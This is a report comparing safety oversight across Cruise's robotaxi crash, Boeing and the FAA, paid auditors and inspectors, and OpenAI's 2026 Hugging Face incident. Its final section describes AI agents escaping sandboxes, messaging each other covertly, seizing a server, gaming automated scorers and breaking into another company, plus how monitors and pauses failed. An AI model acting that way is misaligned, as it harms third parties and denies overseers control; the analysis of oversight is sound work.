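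Halving the fleet had reduced the number of cars that could be involved in a crash like this, but each remaining car had the same software and the same freedom to act. Limiting the number of cars gives people time to investigate but can't correct a dangerous behavior that nobody has found yet.

Cruise met DMV officials on October 3. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise had not mentioned the second movement. Officials learned of it from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

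Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the order worked much like a rollback to a lower autonomy level. The company soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. It also recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash.

### What Cruise's own investigators found

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with the authorities, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the crash. Cruise published their findings in January 2024.

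Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Its software responded to side impacts by pulling over, which is often sensible after a minor scrape because it clears the road, but was dangerous here. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have realized that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It found that the employees who met the regulators already knew about the dragging. They intended to rely on the full video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what the car had done. The firm found no proof that employees had meant to deceive the regulators at these meetings. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus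 them" attitude toward officials. Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed the accident on their car rather than the one with a human driver.

This account can explain why Cruise and the DMV remembered the meeting differently, since Cruise could have played the video without the DMV seeing it properly. But Cruise should still have said the most serious fact about the crash aloud, because a reviewer's knowledge of it should not depend on the quality of a video call.

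Cruise paid for both investigations, which is a reason to treat their findings with caution. Experiments on auditors have tested how much such payment affects findings. Quinn Emanuel's report was still harsh about Cruise's managers. It found no proof of deliberate deception at the meetings, the conclusion that helped Cruise most, but that did not settle the wider question of the company's honesty. Cruise had also sent the federal highway safety agency a report that left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted this false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

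Cruise returned to the road in Phoenix, Arizona, in the spring of 2024, at first with people driving the cars and later with the software driving and a person ready to take over. In December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. California had not yet restored Cruise's driverless permits.

### Speed, information and steps in between

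The DMV was fast once it knew what had happened. It asked for the smaller fleet one day after the fire truck collision, and it suspended the permits 11 days after it received the full video. But because of the missing information, 22 days passed between the October crash and the suspension. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, but this was four and a half months after the Lion Air crash, and China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

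The FAA could act more gradually than California. It could issue certificates itself while Boeing's factories kept running, then share the work with Boeing, then hand it back, and it could raise the production limit by a few airplanes at a time. These steps gave Boeing goals to work toward and gave the FAA new evidence before each decision. California also took a smaller step in August, but getting the October suspension lifted was harder. Cruise had to show that its cars were safe and also that regulators could trust what it told them, which driving tests could not establish.

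The FAA also had a strong practical reason to look for measures short of a shutdown, because US airlines have few other places to buy large jets. San Francisco could do without Cruise, and Waymo still offered rides there. The number of intermediate steps may therefore reflect how much people needed the product as well as how well the regulator had planned.

### Did they act only after harm?

Critics can fairly say that both regulators took their strongest measures only after people were hurt. The FAA grounded the MAX after 346 deaths, and California suspended Cruise after a woman was injured. But both regulators also acted on less serious problems. The FAA took over certification of the 787 because of production problems, and the DMV cut Cruise's fleet after a much less serious collision.

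There were warning signs before the crashes. The FAA's records showed that Boeing was doing a growing share of the certification tasks. Four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing had survey results showing that its checkers were under pressure. In San Francisco, the fire department had complained before the commission voted to expand the service. Any of these could have prompted a closer look or a pause in the expansion.

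It is less certain that a pause would have prevented the accidents. The fire department complained mainly about cars obstructing emergency crews, and a review of that problem might never have tested what a car does when a person is trapped beneath it. A review of the delegated tasks on the MAX would have had a better chance of preventing the crashes, since MCAS was one of the things the FAA needed to examine, but FAA engineers would still have needed the simulator result that Boeing did not have to share.

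Both regulators depended on what the company chose to tell them. The FAA reduced this dependence in the factories by putting its own inspectors there and comparing their results with Boeing's. The DMV had no equivalent source of information about Cruise. It was like a reviewer at the refund company who sees only the payment records the manager brings to a meeting. A duty to report doesn't solve this problem on its own. Cruise had a duty to report the crash to the federal government, and it left out the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging by talking to another agency that knew more than it did.

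## Auditors and inspectors: what payment, assignment and rotation do to findings

Boeing paid the employees who checked its airplanes for the FAA, and Cruise paid the law firm that investigated it. Nobody knows how much payment affected what these reviewers reported, because their work was never repeated under different terms. Researchers in India were able to repeat pollution audits, since a second team could return to the same chimney and measure it again. Studies of restaurant and factory inspections add evidence about the effect of inspectors' familiarity with the businesses they inspect.

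### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, tested the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required teams to be recertified every two years, let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

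*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that regulators, auditors and plants all considered unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at the time. Proper testing at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it thought them useless for enforcement. Industry then sued to end the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them, and lost.

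The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 plants in the study, a randomly chosen 233 came under new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
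3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges did not audit plants in this category, so they were not competing for the work.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

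Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants still under the old rules. The auditors there did not know this would happen, so the researchers could check how reliable ordinary audits were.

Audit reports on dust from boiler chimneys were especially inaccurate. Auditors under the old rules reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, and placed 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the colleges measured the dust, 59 percent of plants were over the limit and only 19 percent were in that range. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Writing down a number just under the limit was apparently cheaper than measuring, so the false reports hid clean plants as well as violators.

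Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. But they still misreported some readings, putting 39 percent of dust readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14 percent.

Many audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they found that it reported a pollutant within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. Because the firms were the same, this difference can't be explained by the new rules attracting more honest auditors.

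### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, where a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the readings varied. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

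The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain why. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, more than 70 percent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities, compared with less than 10 percent for plants less than 50 percent over the limit. With accurate reports, the worst polluters therefore risked closure, while a plant slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter or a citation.

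The estimate of 0.21 also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, since these plants had violated the rules before and other samples from them were also dirty. Still, the evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

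At the refund company, too, an accurate report that the agent is paying strangers will change little if the manager knows that nobody can lower the agent's limit.

### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. So the experiment can't show whether one change alone, such as paying reviewers from a central budget, would give a company most of the benefit.

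The parts seem to depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but expects no repeat measurements can keep the extra money and invent the readings. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone occasionally checks the work. Random assignment also does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the tests. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price, so on average auditors did not profit from becoming honest.

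The timing of the bonus provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules declined during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier at that moment, so auditors had probably still been understating pollution. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed.

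There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements mattered. At plants under the old rules, where auditors had not expected anyone to check them, reports became more accurate when the colleges had recently visited another client of the same audit firm, apparently because auditors realized they might be checked there too.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also followed the auditors for only two years. Over a longer period, the people repeating the measurements might begin to collude with the auditors, so somebody would have to check their work too.

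The three-year limit on audit firms was in force throughout the study, and ordinary audits were still badly wrong. This does not prove that the limit was useless, because the study had no comparison group without it. But rotation is meant to prevent familiarity, and in Gujarat the plant chose both the old auditor and the new one, so both had the same financial reason to please it. Similarly, a company that changes its agent reviewer every year but lets the program manager choose each replacement could end up with a series of reviewers who all want to be hired again.

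### New inspectors and returning ones

A new restaurant inspector may report more violations than the previous one because they are stricter, or because they look harder at an unfamiliar place. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, tried to separate these explanations using inspections in Florida. After adjusting for differences in how inspectors applied the rules, they found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

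Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors look more carefully on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones. If so, inspectors can become less careful by the second visit, which is sooner than most rotation rules are designed for. A limit of several years would not prevent this.

Reminders, like a change of inspector, can restore attention. In the mid-2000s Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld electronic device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, studied inspection records from July 2003 to June 2009 and found that inspectors using the device detected 11 percent more violations. That is nearly as large as the effect of a new inspector, though the two estimates come from different comparisons.

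With a checklist, the inspector keeps everything they know about the site, but the list only covers problems that somebody has already thought of. An agent reviewer could use a list for known risks, such as a payment to a new card straight after a change of address, and still need a newcomer to ask why the agent is allowed to do both.

### Factory audits

Clothing brands, toy companies and other buyers often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. These audits can fail disastrously. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a well-known standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

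Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, looked for patterns in what factory auditors report. They analyzed 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest auditing companies conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. An average audit reported 6.5 violations, in areas such as child labor, working hours, pay and fire safety.

The number of violations usually falls over a series of audits, perhaps because factories fix what the auditors find. Auditors reported nearly one violation fewer in a factory's second audit than in its first, and nearly three fewer in its fourth. Returning auditors can only appear in later audits, so a simple comparison would make them look lenient. Short and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of earlier audits and compared each factory with itself. They also adjusted for the size of the audit team, whether the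 factory knew the date in advance and several conditions in the country.

After these adjustments, audit teams reported 4 percent fewer violations (about 6.2 instead of 6.5) when a member had audited the factory before. They reported 8 percent fewer (about 5.9) when the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

Both differences are much smaller than the change in Gujarat, but the studies measured different things. In Gujarat the researchers changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them, and added repeat measurements. In the factory study, buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit, even when the factory paid. A factory that can't choose whether or when it is audited has less power over its auditor than a plant in Gujarat had. The distinction between paying for an audit and controlling it also matters for AI developers, which may both pay an evaluator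 and control its access to a model.

Other characteristics of the audit teams also mattered:

- Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member went with 0.14 more violations.
- Longer service at the auditing company went with more violations, but the gain from each extra year became smaller.
- Teams of women reported about a third of a violation more than teams of men, and mixed teams nearly half a violation more than teams of men.
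- Surprise visits produced slightly more violations than announced ones, but this difference could easily have been chance.

On these figures, two extra training courses would roughly make up for the violations that a team with a returning auditor fails to report. The figures are correlations, so two courses may not have that effect. But the figures do suggest that a company should not rely on rotation alone, especially if the replacement auditor knows less about the work.

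The auditing company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. Interviews gave Short and colleagues no reason to think that it sent returning auditors to factories with fewer violations. This makes the study more convincing than one in which factories chose their auditors, but it was not an experiment, so factories that were improving for some other reason might have been more likely to see the same auditor again.

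### What a change of reviewer costs

Managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that a returning auditor, who already knew the building and the staff, could finish faster and more cheaply. Few worried about sending the same person back. Clients could influence who was on a team, but hardly any tried.

A financial auditor new to a client also has to learn its books. Duflo and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that assignments longer than one year may be better in complex fields. Naval Reactors, where directors serve eight years, gave experience much more weight.

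Rotation rules differ in how much knowledge they put at risk. When an auditing company replaces one member of a team, the new person can read the old files and question colleagues who worked on earlier audits. When the client has to change companies, the new auditors may have little except the published reports. In 2002, while Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, spoke in favor of mandatory rotation of audit firms, but the final law did not require it. California requires businesses covered by its greenhouse gas rules to switch to a new emissions verification company every six years.

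Every auditor in the factory study worked for the same company, so its results support sending a different person but can't show whether a different company would find more. A new company might bring new methods as well as new people, or it might spend its first year learning what the previous company already knew.

In the factory results, teams with longer service reported more violations, but teams returning to the same factory reported fewer. A company that deploys agents could therefore move experienced reviewers between programs. A reviewer with four years on payment agents would still be new to the refund program, and could leave detailed notes for the next reviewer. A small company with only one agent program would have to borrow or hire an experienced reviewer from outside.

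### More findings or truer ones

The table sets the main results side by side. The last column matters because an inspector can report more violations without being more accurate.

| Change | Study and design | Effect | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay, repeat measurements and a later bonus | Duflo and colleagues: randomized experiment, 473 plants | 80 percent fewer false reports that a reading was within the limit | Auditors' readings against independent measurements |
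| Bonus for accuracy | Duflo and colleagues: change over time within the experiment | Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations | Auditors' readings only |
| New restaurant inspector | Jin and Lee: statistical comparison of inspections | 13 to 18 percent more violations | Violations reported |
| Handheld device with reminders | Jin and Lee: inspection records over six years | 11 percent more violations | Violations detected by inspectors |
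| Returning auditor on the team | Short and colleagues: 16,795 factory audits | 4 percent fewer violations | Violations reported |
| Factory or its agent pays | Short and colleagues: the same audits | 8 percent fewer violations | Violations reported |

Only the Gujarat package was tested in a randomized experiment. The evidence for rotation is correlational, although two studies in very different industries found that unfamiliar reviewers report more problems, and both tried to rule out the most obvious alternative explanations.

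The value of the extra findings is less certain. Short and colleagues cite earlier research which found that inexperienced government inspectors can nit-pick. They don't know the industry well enough to judge which violations are dangerous, so they record everything. An experienced inspector may leave out a minor violation for good reason. If that explains part of the difference, a new reviewer would give managers more to read without making anybody safer, and managers who receive many trivial warnings may stop taking them seriously.

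Some details count against this explanation. The Florida estimate adjusts for how strictly each inspector applies the rules. The factory study included only violations that auditors were supposed to interpret the same way everywhere, and the auditors recorded each item as yes or no, such as whether an emergency exit was locked or emergency lighting was missing. There is less room to argue about a locked door than about a manager's attitude to safety. But a missing first-aid kit and a locked exit each count as one violation, so even an accurate total is a poor measure of danger.

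Rotation probably uncovers some real problems that familiar reviewers miss, but these studies can't show how many or how serious they are. Finding out would require assigning new and returning reviewers at random, then having a separate team check what each had reported and missed. The engineering colleges did this kind of checking in Gujarat.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. That would be difficult with a chimney, but the refund company could easily add 20 invented payments, five of them fraudulent, to a copy of the agent's records and give the copy to both an old reviewer and a new one. If the new reviewer flags all 20, they are suspicious of everything. If the new reviewer flags the right five and the old one finds only three, the company has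 some evidence that the old reviewer has begun to miss things.

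## OpenAI in 2025 and 2026: who could stop the agents and who did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the model behind most of the attack for its own research and did not plan to release it. The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI had a safety committee, but the committee's clearest power was to stop releases.

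### Who held power on paper

Two bodies review safety at OpenAI. One is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from inside the company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, the group assesses how capable the company's most advanced models are and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders. It also oversees the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for models that could become dangerous. On the ladder of powers set out earlier, the group can investigate and advise.

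The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The Decoder listed the other members as Quora's chief executive, a retired general and a former Sony executive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stepped down from the committee in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds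 would allow the release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Delaware's terms also let the committee stop a release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not its investors' profits.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The memorandum gives it oversight of "model development and deployment" and promises a contract with an approval right over the company's safety and security actions in that area. Training is part of development, so a broad reading would include it. But the memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases, and never names training runs, tests or internal use. The contract may be more specific, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticized the restructuring, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed its terms. The campaign's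 earlier assessment noted that the agreements count every decision by the committee's members as a safety and security issue. That would help if the committee tried to stop a training run, but it doesn't establish that the committee has the authority to stop one.

The committee is also only partly independent of the company. In September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Delaware terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September OpenAI had not named one, and the deadline was in late October. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff for overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they probably depend on OpenAI's managers for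 most of what they know, much as the shuttle's safety staff depended on the engineers they were supposed to check.

Even so, the committee has used its power. When the restructuring went through, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But in May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, points out that the public doesn't know when or why this happened. The testimony is good evidence that the committee could slow a release, but it doesn't cover tests or training.

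### Two months of warnings

OpenAI runs many of its agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and meant most of them to work without contact with other agents. In May 2026, some agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity around that time. But the leaders who dealt with the server in July did not know about these messages or understand their significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

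On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which required them to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Responders had identified the right agents two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the failure was more in judgment than in detection.

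The server crashed on July 4 because the agents' activity overloaded it. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took it offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and rebuilt the server, which also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

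Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private code. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. On July 17 OpenAI, still unaware that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and the next day staff found that the credentials their agents had collected matched those taken in the attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

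Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response. Not For Private Gain quotes an employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Staff who have grown used to a problem might well talk about it that way, but one remark can't show how widely people at OpenAI shared this attitude.

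The way staff classified the problem also affected how they responded. In early July, responders treated it as a compromised server and repaired the server. Nobody seems to have asked whether agents that had taken over one server would look for another way out. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behavior doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. NASA's managers had a similar problem when they treated foam loss as an action to complete instead of an anomaly to explain. If a reviewer at OpenAI had been responsible for the classification, the May observation could have become an open incident that somebody had to resolve before the July restart.

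Waiting also created a problem that the refund company would not face. When a manager there lowers the agent's limit, the agent's software stays the same. But OpenAI's agents were still in training when they broke the rules. The company later found that unauthorized messages and attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of this behavior, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it in the July tests. Stopping a model after training can't undo what it has learned, so a reviewer who can act only at release may act too late.

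### What OpenAI stopped and when it restarted

OpenAI stopped or slowed its agents' work several times that summer. The later decisions also involved Astra, the model it was preparing to release next.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Who acted | What stopped | What had to happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool | Staff on call | Nothing | Nothing |
| July 5 | Monitoring tools, after the server failed | Incident responders | The server, the agents' credentials and the hacking tests | Rebuild the server and block the known weakness |
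| July 19–29 | A monitoring tool, then staff comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Incident responders, reporting to executives | ExploitGym, the research model and related models, and much of the agents' network access | Review each use separately, with stricter isolation and monitoring |
| August 7 | Staff running OpenAI's own capability tests | The company, under its Preparedness Framework | Some work on Astra | Put stronger safeguards in place |
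| August 18 (announced) | The company, citing Astra's abilities and the July incident | The company | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Strengthen security and gather evidence that models and safeguards worked as intended |

OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of research models, but on July 29 it found and stopped another version that was still in light use. An order to withdraw an agent has limited value if nobody has a full list of where the agent is running. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company.

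OpenAI also plans to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear in June and July. Even lower-risk hacking tests would not resume automatically, but the company's technical report does not identify who would review each request.

One of the new rules shifts the burden of proof to those who want an activity to continue. When an automated monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27 the default was to let the test continue. Columbia's engineers had needed a rule like this when they could not get their pictures. The decision to pause still belongs to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, and researchers have an interest in finishing their experiments.

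The monitors read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI already used them on much of its other work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many of the agents openly described what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognize this behavior after studying the incident, so testing them on the same incident probably overstates how well they would work on a new one.

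### Slowing down Astra

The August decision on Astra is the best example of OpenAI acting early. After its own tests, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it would do so. The rule did not require anyone to have been hurt, and OpenAI had written it before knowing which model it would delay.

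OpenAI told Axios that Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to the technical report, however, a different research model from the same family as Astra was involved in the separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on July 19, which makes OpenAI's statement slightly less reassuring. OpenAI had trained the two models differently in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behavior, so Astra would not necessarily have acted the same way.

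On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the new security measures would add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI said the measures had come at "great cost" and were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had made them more urgent.

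The largest planned training run remained on hold. On August 26 OpenAI wrote that it was running smaller experiments first, to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted the large run only two days later, on August 28, although the experiments may have begun weeks earlier. The August 26 post described the evidence OpenAI wanted but not who would decide when there was enough. The company needed the results and also had the final say.

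Not For Private Gain also objects that OpenAI was making up the standards as it went. The Preparedness Framework did not yet describe the safeguards a model at the critical level would need, so OpenAI promised to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI announced in August that an update was coming, but designated Astra as critical on September 1 without having made it. The dissenting members of NASA's Return to Flight Task Group had made a similar complaint, that managers built hardware before writing the requirements. Improvised safeguards may still be good, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has met a standard it is still writing, and people under pressure to resume work may be tempted to write a standard they can already meet.

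The campaign raises a related concern about internal use. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and Europe. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking it. This policy deals mostly with models that OpenAI offers to others, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. On that reading, the research model that attacked Hugging Face fell largely outside the policy that carries legal penalties.

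### Six days of outside review

OpenAI invited two organizations to examine how the agents had behaved: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

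The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

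They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Some recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but still took part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

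That differs somewhat from OpenAI's account, which names looking up solutions online as a primary cause, although it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that try to find out how they will be graded.

The outside team also checked whether its evidence was representative. OpenAI had selected the first batch of about 285 records by searching for signs of intrusion, which could have given a distorted picture. For the last visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 records chosen by a simpler search for any contact with the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to an agent in their collection, and estimated that those agents accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message traffic. This tested whether OpenAI had handed over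 a fair selection, a purpose similar to that of the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

The three investigators could not have read all the material by hand in the time they had, so they relied on AI agents to analyze it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators overlooked for some time, and they often took the attacking agents' account at face value. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have caught it. They warned readers about all of this.

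OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine and publish. It chose the period for investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the team examined dated from July 7 or later. It could remove any information that was not already public, and it limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private version had more than 100. OpenAI also suggested changes, some of which led the investigators to revise the report's emphasis and tone. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their decisions about the text.

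The report was independent in some respects, although a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong argued that, under these terms, nobody could call it independent in any sense. The investigators disclosed the terms, stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important without their saying so, and published findings that embarrassed the company. They also gave readers a good deal of evidence to judge, in 91 pages against 37 for OpenAI's technical report, by the count in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the commenter was right that OpenAI could have ended the arrangement or declined to invite them again. An investigator who hopes to return has a reason to be tactful, as did an auditor in Gujarat who wanted the plant's business the next year.

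The scope was probably a greater limitation than the editing. The team did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate, or how OpenAI investigated the incident. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why people let the test continue on June 27 and restarted it on July 7.

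The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data. At OpenAI, the team could neither run the most important model nor analyze its training data. Evaluators who arrive after an incident also can't catch the warnings that come before it, which is one argument for embedded evaluators, who have continuing access.

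### Would an independent authority have helped?

OpenAI's managers showed that they could stop work when they believed a problem was serious. They shut down a whole family of research models and delayed their largest training run, despite the expense. The Astra decision came before any known harm from that model. These decisions are evidence against the claim that a company will never restrain its own agents.

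The earlier failures are better evidence for independence. By July 7, agents had used the internet without permission, communicated secretly and taken control of a server. The restart depended on closing the weakness that staff knew about. An independent reviewer might have asked the company for evidence that the agents could not find another weakness, or at least asked it to turn on the monitoring it already used elsewhere. Either request would have delayed the test, but the reviewer could have made it without predicting an attack on Hugging Face.

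That reviewer would have needed to know about the May observations, which even the incident leaders had not fully understood. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether the board's committee had heard about them. Once the break-in was known, OpenAI (2026) promised in its first announcement that the committee would oversee the investigation. An independent body with legal backing therefore existed throughout, but no public account shows it taking part in the decisions of June and early July, and its independence could not help if nobody told it about the problem.

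Changes to OpenAI's safety staff may have made such problems harder to raise. In July the company moved safety work back into its research organization, and its head of safety left. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the preparedness team as the third safety group that OpenAI has broken up. Placing safety specialists among researchers can help them see problems early, as it does at Naval Reactors. But they may then answer to managers who need the research to continue, and OpenAI has nothing like the eight-year term that protects the director of Naval Reactors.

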